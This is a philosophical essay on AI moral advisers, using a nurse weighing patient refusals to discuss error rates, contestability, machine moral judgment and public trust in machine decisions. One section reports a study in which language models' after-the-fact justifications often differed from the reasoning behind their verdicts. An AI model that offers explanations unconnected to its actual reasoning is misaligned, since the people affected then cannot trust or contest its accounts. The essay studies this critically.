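The gap between the two burdens is wider when the nurse is good at his job. Suppose he errs in only 10% of cases. Reviewing all his decisions would then gain 0.5 per decision and cost 2. A machine that errs in 30% of cases would be a very bad replacement for him. But if there are only two options, and the machine's mistakes are independent of his, they disagree in 34% of cases, with the nurse wrong in 7% and the machine wrong in 27%. So when they disagree, the chance that he is wrong is 0.07/0.34, or about 21%, well above the threshold of 13%. The machine can therefore pick out the decisions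 he should look at again, even though it errs three times as often as he does. It would be a poor source of answers about those decisions, since it is wrong in nearly four out of five of them.

*Limitations of Computational Morality* (Richter, 2026) discusses a related point about people made by the philosopher Sarah McGrath. If someone disagrees with you on a moral question, and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are, you ought to accept that you might be wrong. In the model, two parties with equal error rates are indeed equally likely to be the mistaken one when they disagree. But the nurse's case shows that even a much less reliable dissenter can give you a reason to think again, though not a reason to give way.

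An inconsistency raises p further. If two cases are alike and exactly one of the nurse's conflicting judgments is wrong, then p is 0.5 for each, as far as the adviser can tell. The rule then reduces to a − b > 2c/L, or 0.04 with the numbers above. So the review helps only if the nurse is more likely to give up the wrong judgment than the right one. If he restores consistency by tossing a coin, he gains nothing on average, however obvious the inconsistency was.

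The result is sensitive to b. If b were 0.1 instead of 0.05, the gain in the original example would fall to 2 and only just cover the cost. Experiments can show how often people change their minds. Wolff, for example, found that first decisions became much less stable once advice opposed them. But a change of mind may be either a correction or a new mistake, and telling these apart requires an independent source of right answers. A reappraising adviser was attractive partly because it can work without such a source in individual cases, but anyone who claims that it improves decisions overall needs one.

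The model also assigns every mistake the same loss, although pressing a patient who wants to be left alone is a different wrong from abandoning a frightened one. It counts each judgment as right or wrong, but the guidance on refusals may permit the nurse either to ask again or to let the matter rest. It treats each review as separate, but a nurse who gets ten suggestions in a shift will probably give the tenth less thought, so a falls as the number of suggestions rises. It also assigns no value to a review that improves the reasons for a verdict without changing it.

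### The adviser's record

A long series of suggestions may be harder to defend than a single one, even if each satisfies the rule. Suppose the nurse accepts 50 refusals and challenges 50, with 10 mistakes in each group. One adviser suggests a review of every refusal he accepts and none that he challenges. Another suggests a review of all 100. With the same a and b as before, the resulting mistakes are as follows.

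| | Wrongly left alone | Wrongly pressed | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reviews of acceptances only | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Reviews of every decision | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The one-sided adviser reduces the total, and every suggestion it makes is justified. It also increases the number of patients whom staff wrongly press to change their minds, because it leads staff to challenge some decisions they had rightly accepted and never prompts them to reconsider a wrong challenge. Nobody could discover this by inspecting the suggestions one at a time. The hospital has to be able to defend the cases in which the adviser made no suggestion as well as those in which it did.

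The nurse can't easily check this himself. O'Neill and colleagues point out that an assistant has to present options and information in some format, that the order of presentation affects people's reasoning, and that this may narrow the range of actions a user considers. Designers make many such choices, and users are unaware of most of them. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that a user could ever adequately confirm that an assistant was serving his values and not somebody else's. A hospital that recorded all decisions, made with and without suggestions, could at least see which way its adviser was biased.

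O'Neill and colleagues also warn that an assistant may lead people to adopt beliefs without adequate reasons. In their example, Flora, who cares about animals, visits her grandmother, who has lovingly cooked her a chicken. Suppose that, given Flora's values, the best thing to do is to eat it. According to the philosopher Philip Nickel, a moral action has to come from an understanding of what morality requires. Flora's action might therefore not count as moral if she eats the chicken only because her assistant recommends it, without recognising that she should appreciate her grandmother's efforts. She would also be no better prepared to decide what to do in a similar situation.

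People defer to each other on moral questions, and sometimes this is justified. O'Neill and colleagues mention low-stakes matters, advice on how to put shared values into practice, and hard questions on which others can reasonably be expected to do better. They suspect that deferring to a machine is different, because our willingness to rely on other people may depend on being able to hold them responsible for what they tell us. In 2022 they also doubted that machines could explain their advice in terms a person would recognise as moral reasons. Language models now produce such reasons on request, but users may not take them in. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which advice with an argument moved people no more than advice without one.

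The worry can also apply to a suggestion to reconsider, even though it contains no conclusion for the user to adopt. The nurse may take the suggestion itself as a mark against his decision and reverse it. He would then hold a new judgment for no reason, which is worse than following a recommendation that came with an argument. So an adviser that suggests reappraisal should say what prompted it. If the message mentions the sedative, the nurse can find out whether the patient is still drowsy and decide on that basis. O'Neill and colleagues accept that a user who decides for reasons acquired in this way does not depend on the advice itself.

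In the eyes of observers, an adviser that names an action must justify almost as much as an agent that takes it. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people considered a dilemma about sacrificing one person for the common good. They rated a robot more favourably if it advised a human by the norms it would have followed when acting itself, whatever they expected of the human. They partly excused a person who could not bring himself to sacrifice someone, but seemed to prefer a human adviser who recommended the sacrifice, so human advisers may not get the same allowance. These findings concern how people perceive advisers and don't settle what an adviser ought to justify, but they suggest that "I only gave advice" is a weak defence for a machine that has told someone what to do.

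### What an agent owes the people it affects

An agent's verdict can be well supported and still be wrong. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hypothetical hospital robot that looks after three patients in separate rooms. Patients can call it but cannot tell it how urgent their request is, because they might be tempted to always claim the highest urgency. The robot has to work with probabilities, so it may act sensibly on what it knows and still fetch one patient a glass of water while another needs resuscitation.

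Someone who saw only the outcome could not tell this from a malfunction. Baum and his co-authors conclude that good behaviour is not enough to justify trust in a machine with incomplete information, which must also be able to explain its actions and argue for them in a way people understand. They also hold that systems advising politicians and judges should, at least in principle, be able to justify their outputs on request. An adviser must therefore also explain itself, but by saying why it raised the matter rather than why it acted.

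In a second version of the example, the robot is in a patient's room and has enough power to resuscitate him, but not to reach its charging station afterwards. It expects further emergencies, and if these are likely enough, leaving to recharge has the higher expected value. Baum, Hermanns and Speith object that at least some ethicists would want it to stay, and that people who saw it leave would not come to trust it. They want explicit principles that rule out such behaviour in advance. A defender of expected value could reply that the later patients also have a claim on the robot, even though they are not in the room. But the patient who is there would have to be someone who could be asked to accept that reply, which is a stricter requirement than calculating the expected value correctly.

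The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished justification that a person works out alone, addressed to nobody in particular, from justification addressed to those affected, who can contest it. An agent owes the second kind. When a program advises the nurse, he can put the concerns it flags into his own words, hear the patient's objections and change his mind. When a robot acts on its own judgment, nobody is there to do this. If the robot is built like GRACE, with a separate module that records the reason for each limit on its conduct, there is at least an identifiable reason that the patient can contest.

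How much support a machine's verdict needs before the machine acts on it depends on who would decide in its place. On a hospital ward, that is usually a nurse with ten minutes to spare. In a car about to hit a pedestrian, it is a driver who would react too late, so a verdict with modest support may be good enough.

### Grounds for objecting

People can hold an agent to account only if they know what kind of objection to make. Aijaz's *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* proposes five grounds for contesting one. The table applies them, with illustrative ward examples, to a robot that has accepted a patient's refusal.

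| Ground | The objection | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The verdict has bad consequences, breaks a duty or shows bad character | The robot left a frightened patient without help |
| Epistemological | The machine's information was false, incomplete or irrelevant | It did not know about the sedative |
| Explainable | Nobody can find out why the machine decided as it did | Staff can see the decision but no reason for it |
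| Empirical | The information was right, but the decision did not work as intended | The robot also cancelled her pain relief |
| Evaluative | People cannot give feedback, intervene or override | The nurse had no way to reopen the case |

The objector also records the phase of the product's life in which the objection arises and how far the effects reach, from the individual and those close to her to society and the whole world. Aijaz writes this as P ∩ E ∩ S ⇒ C, where P is the phase, E the grounds, S the spheres of influence and C the resulting contestation. The notation looks more precise than it is, because P, E and S are scores that the objector assigns on no fixed scale. The scores are meant to let people compare the urgency of different cases on a chart.

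Aijaz developed the framework by posing questions about such machines and answering them through dialogue with experts. It is useful as a checklist, because a patient who feels that a robot has wronged her may not know whether her complaint concerns its facts, its values or what it left unsaid. However, it does not determine which complaints should succeed. An objector may appeal to any valid ethical theory that captures the relevant information and does not spread personal bias. The patient's family could therefore object that the robot accepted her refusal, while she objects that it told them, and someone would still have to judge between them.

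Aijaz acknowledges that timing is a further difficulty. People usually object after a machine is in use, and in medicine or war there may be no time to object before the harm is done. Machines may also make millions of decisions about individuals before a problem affects enough people to attract attention. Aijaz calls the evaluative ground the most important of the five, because ethics is so subjective, and wants a human's decision to take precedence over the machine's. An adviser meets that condition because the nurse can ignore it, but a robot working alone at night meets it only if someone has given the patient a way to stop it.

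### Putting a model's reasons under questioning

Contesting a verdict also requires that the machine's reasons stand up to questions, and researchers have begun to test whether those of language models do. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models, since overtaken by newer releases, 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. They scored how well each model could defend whatever verdict it reached. The test had four phases:

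1. The model gave a verdict. The researchers separated the reasoning it produced beforehand from the justification it presented to the reader.
2. Another model classified each text under an argument scheme, a common pattern of argument such as argument from consequences or from analogy. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors compiled these schemes, and each comes with critical questions that could defeat an argument of that type. The classifying model rephrased the questions to fit the dilemma.
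3. The tested model answered the questions.
4. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the answers on criteria from the logician Trudy Govier. Are the premises acceptable, are they relevant, and do they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion? The judges also scored the defence as a whole.

If a model generated the argument that the nurse should accept the refusal because the patient values her independence, a critical question might be whether a second conversation would threaten that independence.

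In 89.6% of cases, the two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the rest. Models mostly defended themselves well, with average scores from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 18.2% of the defences failed on at least one criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which failed in 54.8% of cases, and Llama 3.3, which failed in 50.6%, accounted for about two thirds of the failures. Claude was also one of the judges, but the other judge, GPT-5.4, failed Claude's defences at essentially the same rate.

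Failed defences were almost always relevant, but they fell short on grounds. They were about as long as the good ones but hedged more. Words such as "might" and "could" made up about 13 in every 1,000 words of the defences with the weakest grounds, and about 9 in the others. Under questioning, the models tended to weaken their claims without withdrawing them, and they contradicted or abandoned their original argument outright in only 2.1% of cases.

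The comparison between reasoning and justification matters more for accountability. The reasoning a model produced before its verdict held up slightly better than the justification it gave afterwards, by about 0.02 to 0.04 on most criteria. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because models had both texts in front of them when defending their reasoning but only one when defending their justification. The justification also used a different argument scheme from the reasoning in about 20% to 42% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning texts to about 16% of the justifications. A patient who asks such a machine why it accepted her refusal may therefore hear a good argument that played little part in the decision. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this for GPT-5.4, because the model returned its reasoning in encrypted form.

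A good score is only a first step towards meeting the standard for a moral agent. The test does not measure whether a verdict is right, and two models could defend opposite verdicts equally well. Henselmans and colleagues present it as a minimal filter that catches defences which contradict themselves or rest on false premises. They add that the models they tested withstood the questions but failed separate tests of whether their moral verdicts cohere, so being able to defend a verdict does not imply being able to keep to it.

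The scoring also rewards steadfastness, which is not always a virtue in either role. A model that narrows its claim after a hard question loses marks on grounds, even if the concession was warranted. If the patient tells the robot something it had not considered, the robot ought to give way. An adviser that could not admit doubt about its suggestion would be no help to the nurse. Henselmans and colleagues recognise this and call for tests that give a model a role and responsibilities, with another party who can accept or reject its concessions.

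## Why might an adviser decline to claim moral judgment?

A program that only suggests a second look has less to justify than one that gives verdicts, and that could be reason enough for a cautious designer. Philosophers and computer scientists have offered other reasons. Some hold that a machine's verdict would not be a moral judgment at all, however good the reasons printed beside it. The program's designers, rather than the program itself, decide whether it will ever tell the nurse that he ought to accept a refusal, and they may have quite different reasons for ruling that out.

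### The machine's own status

Susan Leigh Anderson argues that building an adviser lets its builders put off a question they cannot yet answer, which is the ethical status of the machine itself. Her paper, *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics*, starts from an Isaac Asimov story about Andrew, a robot that seeks recognition as a human being. She argues that anyone who builds an autonomous ethical machine has to judge its ethical status, which is particularly hard to do.

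The question is partly whether the machine is responsible for what it does and partly whether its own interests count. On the usual view, Anderson notes, an agent is responsible only if it could have done otherwise, though philosophers disagree about what that means. Egoism tells an agent to consider only itself. Every other ethical theory, she points out, tells it to consider others as well as itself, assuming that the agent has moral status. A robot that weighed everyone's welfare would therefore need to determine whether to include its own, while a program that advises a nurse can leave itself out.

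There is also no agreed test of moral status. If the test is self-consciousness, a monkey that recognises itself in a mirror may pass. If rights require the ability to behave morally, young children have none, which hardly anyone believes.

The best reply is that people have built acting machines without settling whether a robot can be wronged. Alan Winfield's team simply stipulated that people come before robots. That was easy to accept because nobody seriously thinks that an e-puck has interests, but it would be harder to accept for a machine like Asimov's Andrew.

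Even if the argument succeeds, it only supports advising over acting, and an adviser could still give verdicts. MedEthEx, which Anderson helped to build, does this by recommending a specific action.

### Moral microscopes and weather forecasts

Metaethics is the study of what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true. Frank and Klincewicz (2016) argue in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* that engineers who want a machine to make such judgments have to take a position on these questions. Klincewicz does not object to machines that discuss ethics, since he also proposed the program that would argue with John about racism.

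Moral realists think that actions are right or wrong whatever anyone believes, much as a glass of water contains bacteria or doesn't. On this view, a machine might detect moral facts that people miss, and Frank and Klincewicz compare such a machine to a microscope. If moral properties have effects in the world, as some realists think, the machine might detect effects that people don't notice. It might also avoid known human biases, such as feeling less for each victim as the number of victims grows.

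But it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether the moral microscope works. Suppose it reports that the nurse should accept today's refusal. He can only test that answer by wide reflective equilibrium. If it fits, he has learned little that he could not have worked out himself. If it does not, he has to decide whether to trust the machine over his own most careful thinking, and another report from the machine will not help him decide.

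Someone who doubts a microscope can check it on things large enough to see without one. The nearest moral equivalent is to test the machine on cases where ethicists agree, as the MedEthEx team did, and then trust it on the rest. That inference is weak because the test doesn't show how the machine handles whatever made ethicists disagree about the remaining cases.

Moral antirealists think there are no moral facts in the world for a machine to detect. In Hume's image, people gild or stain a morally neutral world with their own sentiments. On this view, a machine can at most reproduce how people form moral judgments. Frank and Klincewicz compare such a machine to a weather model, which takes in conditions and forecasts the outcome. Realists can build one too, since modelling human psychology does not require deciding whether that psychology tracks moral facts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's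 kidney model is a machine of this kind. Its designers therefore have a principled reason to call its output a prediction, and anyone who thinks moral machines can only forecast would have to call every adviser's output a prediction too.

### Judging without caring

Frank and Klincewicz then consider what kind of mental state a moral judgment is. Cognitivists hold that it is a belief, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that it is more like a desire or an emotion, so that "stealing is wrong" expresses the speaker's disapproval of stealing. Non-cognitivism explains why people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what is right. It has trouble explaining sentences such as "if stealing is wrong, then stealing bread is wrong", which a person can accept without disapproving of stealing. The conditional advice that Giubilini and Savulescu describe also contains an "ought"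 that nobody asserts outright, and it fits cognitivism better.

The dispute that bears most directly on advisers is about motivation. Motivational internalism is the view that whoever sincerely makes a moral judgment is thereby at least somewhat moved to act on it. From this a short argument follows:

1. Whoever sincerely judges an action wrong has at least some motivation not to do it.
2. An advisory program has no motivation.
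3. So an advisory program does not judge any action wrong.

The standard test case is the psychopath, who can tell right from wrong about as well as other people but does not care. Internalists say he makes moral judgments only in inverted commas, repeating what other people call wrong. On their view, an adviser that printed "you ought to ask her again" would be doing something similar, so its designers would have good reason not to present the sentence as a judgment.

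Externalists reject the first premise. They think that a moral judgment motivates people only if they also have some further desire, such as the desire to be a good person, and that the psychopath judges correctly but lacks that desire. If they are right, an adviser could make moral judgments without caring about anything. Engineering can't settle which view is right, but Frank and Klincewicz observe that the internalist's machine would be far harder to build, partly because nobody knows what motivation would be for an AI.

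The second premise fits an adviser better than a machine that acts. In GRACE, when the verdict is that a type of action is forbidden, the machine doesn't do it, and that connection is at least the outward part of what internalists look for. A program that only prints its verdict lacks even this connection. So if internalism is true, it gives advisers a reason not to claim moral judgment that it may not give machine agents, although one would expect an argument for leaving judgment to others to apply more strongly to machines that act.

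Frank and Klincewicz conclude that a combination of antirealism, cognitivism and externalism would require the least work from an engineer. The machine would issue moral judgments as sentences, which programs handle well. The sentences need not correspond to any moral reality or move the machine to do anything. Philosophers rarely hold this combination of views. The closest match is fictionalism, according to which moral claims are systematically mistaken but people should go on making them for practical reasons.

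The design doesn't require antirealism. A machine can produce moral sentences whether or not moral facts exist, so its engineer can take no position on the question. Frank and Klincewicz also concede the main weakness of the exercise, that being easy to implement doesn't make a view any truer. If internalism is correct, the least demanding machine makes no moral judgments at all.

A machine can also fall short for reasons unrelated to feeling. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) does not require consciousness for an AI to have its own ethics, but does require that it derive the principles it should follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds an inconsistency. Lu argues that current language models fail because they produce moral sentences by predicting the next token and cannot work out for themselves which principles to abide by. This argument fits poorly with Lu's own test,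 which concerns what a system can do rather than how it does it. Whether a model can derive and revise principles should be tested directly.

Lu's comparison with games is more instructive. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers credited its search and the evaluation rules that people had written for it. When AlphaGo beat the best Go players, professionals began to study its moves, and crediting it with insight became natural. But AlphaGo's strange moves counted as insight because they won games. If a machine proposed a strange moral principle, there would be no score to show whether it was right, so the problem of checking the moral microscope returns.

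### Standing behind one's words

The objections so far concern the nature of a machine's judgment, but Robert Sparrow (2021) focuses on who makes the judgment. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, he draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it.

Sparrow imagines a man named Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam asks the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do all they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Zack left no instructions. He spent his career as a utilitarian philosopher arguing for the greatest good of the greatest number, but he did not always live by that principle. Adam loves his father and cannot decide, so he installs an app that very accurately reproduces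 what a panel of ethicists would say. He does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

Sparrow hopes most readers will find Adam shallow for relying on an app to make a moral decision. They will not think the same of Brian, who uses an app to work out mortgage repayments, or of Charles, who lets a good mechanic diagnose his car. Anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, but nobody else can make Adam's decision, because any remorse will be about what Adam did and not about the app's deliberations.

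Adam may still ask for advice, and Sparrow agrees that doing so can show he takes the matter seriously. But only some people have something to say about such a decision, even if others use the same words. Someone who has sat through a parent's last illness can speak with an authority that a glib stranger lacks. A machine has no such life to draw on, and no face or body with which to show that it understands what is at stake. Sparrow concludes that it can advise only in the way a book can.

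This is less of a limitation than it sounds, at least for a reappraising adviser. Sparrow allows that facts and new ways of framing a dilemma are worth the same whoever supplies them. If a program tells a nurse that his patient took a sedative an hour before she refused, that fact is just as relevant even though the program has no life history. But if the program adds "so you ought to ask her again", it lacks the standing to give that judgment any weight of its own.

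Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, responds with a case about a different Adam, who has lived for a long time with Hal, an AI that can predict most of his choices. Time is short and he is paralysed by distress. He looks for the person who knew his father best and realises that it is himself, so he turns to Hal, which knows him best. He takes Hal's advice, knowing that the responsibility is his. Gogoshin expects readers to find nothing to criticise in this.

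The case of Hal and Adam gives Sparrow less trouble than it seems to. Hal's advice matters to Adam because it is drawn from Adam's own values and history. Hal predicts what Adam would choose, which requires no moral authority. Gogoshin grants this, saying that Hal need not have values of its own and that the case does not show an AI to be an ethical expert. The prediction is also open to doubt, since a record of Adam's ordinary choices may be a poor guide to a choice he has never faced.

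Gogoshin makes a better point in reply to Sparrow's remark that a sentiment can be profound from a moral exemplar and banal on a tea towel. A reader might see a message on a tea towel without knowing who put it there, think it over and decide to live by it. Whatever authority the message has then comes from the reader's own reflection. Gogoshin adds that most wrongdoing comes from weakness, selfishness and inattention, and much less from not knowing what is right, so advisers' authority may matter less than Sparrow supposes.

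### The case for artificial moral experts

Sparrow denies that there is any such thing as ethical expertise. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, defend it against four objections.

Some argue that there can be no moral experts because expertise needs facts and ethics has none. Defenders of moral expertise reply that this assumes that moral realism is false, and that people recognise expert economists and film critics whose work depends on value judgments. Another objection is that moral philosophers disagree, but doctors do too, and the sensible response is to consult more than one. Others claim that everyone is already a moral expert, and defenders answer that some people are better at it than others. The last objection is that following an expert gives up one's autonomy. Defenders point out that patients choose their doctors and decide whether to take the advice.

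They define a moral expert as someone who knows what people ought to do, or who can at least help people see more clearly what they have good moral reasons for doing. The second half of that definition lets them count Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant, which mostly asks questions, as a candidate for artificial moral expertise. Their use of "moral advice" includes telling someone torn between several options which considerations to take into account.

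The weak point is how to recognise an expert. Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest checking how often a supposed expert answers moral questions correctly and how life has gone for those who took its advice. Using the first method on a machine requires already knowing the answers it was supposed to supply. An adviser that asks questions is easier to assess, because the nurse can see for himself whether a question about the sedative was a good one. The two sides are closer on this kind of adviser than their titles suggest. Sparrow can accept its questions as he accepts a book's, and Rodríguez-López and Rueda can call it an expert even if it never gives a verdict.

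### Nothing to gain

The computer scientist Drew McDermott raises a different difficulty, concerning temptation. He separates a machine that reasons about ethics from one that makes ethical decisions, and argues that adding the power to decide does not turn the first into the second. Ethical reasoning involves drawing analogies between cases, working out whether vague precepts apply, and resolving conflicts among them, all of which he considers extremely hard. But to make an ethical decision, a being must also know what an ethical conflict is, which McDermott takes to be a clash between self-interest and what ethics prescribes.

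At the end of a twelve-hour shift, the nurse's own interests can conflict with his duty to the patient. A second conversation would keep him on the ward, while accepting the refusal is both defensible and convenient. A program that compares his two patients has no such personal interest. McDermott constructs a fanciful scenario in which a program seems to face a conflict of this kind, but argues that its predicament would still not be a real one. On his view, an adviser only reasons about moral questions, and its designers should not describe it as doing more.

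The obvious reply is that disinterest usually qualifies someone to judge. People want a judge to have no stake in the case, and Firth's ideal observer is disinterested by definition. Some members of the public seem to agree. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) asked 302 people about AI that either checks whether others comply with moral standards or makes moral decisions itself. Of those asked about checking, 35% cited AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those asked about deciding.

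Given this reply, McDermott's point shows at most that a machine without interests cannot be an ethical decision-maker like the nurse, who may deserve credit for staying late. It does not show that the machine reasons any worse about the patient. An adviser can also take the nurse's temptation into account, by noting how late it is, without ever having felt tempted itself.

### Someone to answer for the verdict

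A patient knows whom to ask about a nurse's decision, but if a robot decides, the Andersons blame its misconduct on the people who designed and built it, who may never have heard of the patient. Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion from the claim that machines cannot feel remorse. He argues that designers and users bear all the ethical responsibility for the use of AI, even in situations they could not foresee. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use AI when the stakes are high enough.

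Moral disagreement is another reason for an adviser not to claim moral judgment. Two good nurses may disagree about a difficult case in which a patient refuses treatment, and each can defend their view to the patient and to the other nurse. A program that gave verdicts throughout a health service would settle the question the same way on every ward, without anyone having decided that it should be settled. Rodríguez-López and Rueda think that people exaggerate moral disagreement, since different theories often reach the same conclusion and many disputes turn out to be about facts. But their advice to consult several experts when experts disagree still fits a program that presents several views better than one that chooses one.

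Both lines of thought assume that the machine itself cannot be responsible for a verdict. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) challenges a common reason for this assumption, that only a conscious being can be a moral agent. Semler uses "moral agent" in a demanding sense, to mean an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to feel pain. Semler argues that each of four capacities required for moral agency can exist without consciousness.

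- *Action.* Acting intentionally takes beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything, and can want a marker pen in order to write on a whiteboard without any particular sensation of wanting.
- *Moral concepts.* A being that had never felt pain could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad and how it changes behaviour. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels.
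- *Responsiveness to reasons.* The being must notice morally relevant features, count them for or against an action, and decide differently when they differ. People do this partly through feeling, but feelings also mislead them.
- *Understanding.* This is the ability to follow and give explanations of why something is wrong, and to carry them over to similar cases. People understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

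The natural objection to the octopus example is that the people in it have at least felt some pain of their own. The philosopher Carissa Véliz holds that a moral agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that such understanding is possible is partly speculative. But Semler argues that opponents must explain what this small amount of feeling adds.

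Semler also has an answer to the internalist. On a widely held account, a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. A being without feelings could in that sense want others to be well off, and so have the motivation that the first premise of the internalist argument requires. This answer helps a machine that acts but does little for an adviser that takes no part in any action.

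Suppose that a being of this kind harms a patient. It can explain what it did wrong and offer to compensate her, but it feels nothing. Semler sees no reason to deny that it is responsible. Sparrow would deny it, and theories that base responsibility on emotions such as resentment and guilt would support his view. Semler does not claim that any such machine exists, and says that simple chatbots do not qualify, so for now the hospital's surest way to have a moral agent in the demanding sense at the bedside is to leave the verdict to the nurse. Semler also leaves room for the view that conscious agents ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing, but insists that its defenders argue for it case by case.

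### Deciders and advisers in experiments

A hospital has to consider what patients will accept, whatever philosophers conclude. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports a series of experiments with participants from the United States and Canada. In most of them, about 240 people read a scenario in which either a machine or a human made a decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that machine or human to make it.

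| Decision | Machine decides | Human decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Whether to grant parole | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 |

The gap remained when the outcome was good, so an expectation that machines would decide badly does not fully explain it. It was smaller in the surgery cases than in the others. The failed surgery and missile strike scenarios described the machine as totally lacking in compassion, which may have influenced the answers, but the gap persisted when Bigman and Gray repeated the missile scenario without that description (1.65 against 2.77). Participants saw machines as less able to think than humans and almost wholly unable to feel, and these perceptions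 statistically accounted for much of the difference.

One experiment asked 100 participants who should decide whether to operate on a child hit by a car. The child would probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spine but had a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. Four participants wanted a computer system to decide, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the system's recommendation.

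Bigman and Gray call this study relatively inconclusive and urge caution. The sample was small, and the doctor advised by a machine was also a compromise between the other two options, which may have attracted people for that reason alone. The adviser recommended an answer, so the results don't show how people would receive one that only suggested another look. Almost a third of participants did not want the machine involved even as an adviser.

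Evidence of skill made the machine's decisions more acceptable, but giving it an emotional voice did not do so significantly. When the doctor and the system each had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the system. When the system's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. The effect depended on making the comparison obvious. It is also hard to transfer to moral verdicts, because a hospital can count successful operations but cannot in the same way count the refusals that a nurse was right to accept.

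Later studies point the same way, although none of those described here repeats the choice between doctor, machine and advised doctor. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants rated it less permissible for an AI to decide than for a human driver, in dilemmas that set one pedestrian, or the driver, against two pedestrians. The study of AI as a checker of moral compliance found that people's average preference for AI was stronger in that role (46.9) than in making moral decisions (34.5). People who resisted letting AI make moral decisions mostly explained that moral situations are unique.

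Giving a machine an advisory role does not remove people's distrust of it. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report four studies with 2,604 participants in total, who trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. Participants trusted both kinds less when they gave utilitarian advice, such as to sacrifice one person to save several. Even those who agreed with the machine's advice expected to disagree with the machine more often in future than with a human adviser. A designer who calls a machine an adviser to win patients' trust would therefore only partly succeed, though mistrust is not evidence that the machine's advice is bad.

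### Cannot, should not, need not

Internalism, McDermott's account of temptation and Sparrow's claim about remorse are all used to argue that a machine *cannot* judge, or cannot decide as a moral being does. Each rests on a thesis that philosophers dispute and no experiment will settle. If one of them is right, an adviser that withholds verdicts isn't showing restraint, because it has no verdicts to give, and a setting that claimed to turn verdicts on would be mislabelled. A machine that acts would be just as dangerous without judgment, and it could still do good, as a car does when it brakes for a pedestrian.

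The arguments from responsibility and moral disagreement are reasons why a machine *should not* judge, even if it would judge well. Their strength depends on the setting, from strong on a ward, where a nurse is there to answer to the patient, to weak in the half second before a crash. Sparrow's complaint is also of this kind, because it is chiefly a criticism of Adam, who should not have handed over the decision even to a perfectly accurate app.

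Anderson's argument shows only that machine ethics can begin without a machine that judges, and the public's reluctance shows only that it may be imprudent to begin with a machine that decides. If people come to trust machines, or settle what status to give them, a designer who relied only on these reasons would no longer have an objection to adding verdicts. But a designer who withheld verdicts so that the nurse would remain answerable would still have the same reason to withhold them.

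## Does an adviser that gives no verdict still steer the decision?

Withholding a machine's verdicts keeps a hospital's nurses answerable only if it also removes the machine's influence. The main objection to reappraising advisers is that the influence remains, because a program has to embody moral choices before it can suggest anything.

### Choosing what to question

Suppose the program reminds the nurse that last month he reopened a refusal like today's. It has then picked one decision out of the many he made that shift, treated one earlier patient as similar, and left out the patients whose refusals he accepted. Each choice reflects someone's view of what matters when a patient refuses treatment. A designer who thought that staff mostly wear patients down would have built a program that interrupts the nurse on his way back to the bedside. Neither program gives a verdict, but after a year,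 patients on a ward using one might be getting quite different treatment from patients on a ward using the other.

Liu and colleagues make a similar point about the ground rules an adviser would need. A designer who builds in "avoid racial discrimination" has already sided against a user who wants to favour minority-owned businesses.

The wording of a suggestion adds to the problem. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for what a remark conveys beyond its literal meaning. People seldom ask "are you sure?" at random, so the question implies that there is some reason for doubt. The nurse knows that the program lets most of his decisions pass, so when it interrupts, he can reasonably infer that something is wrong with this one. On this view, a suggestion to reconsider is an implied verdict. It may even be worse than an open one, because the nurse has no stated claim to argue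 against.

Calling a program something else doesn't stop it from giving moral advice. In *On Computable Morality* (2011), Blay Whitby observes that machines were already giving moral advice, and even making moral decisions, in many contexts, and that it was unclear how people would react as they became more aware of this. Software that sorts a surgical waiting list, for instance, advises on which patients should wait longer in pain, though its makers would probably call it scheduling.

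I think the objection defeats any claim that a reappraising adviser is neutral, but it does not yet show that the adviser's choices amount to verdicts. The view that a frightened patient's refusal deserves a second look is a moral view, but a nurse can share it and still accept the refusal after looking. How much the adviser's suggestion differs from a verdict depends on how strongly it influences the nurse, and in which direction. Most of the relevant experiments tested explicit recommendations, which are stronger than a suggestion to reconsider.

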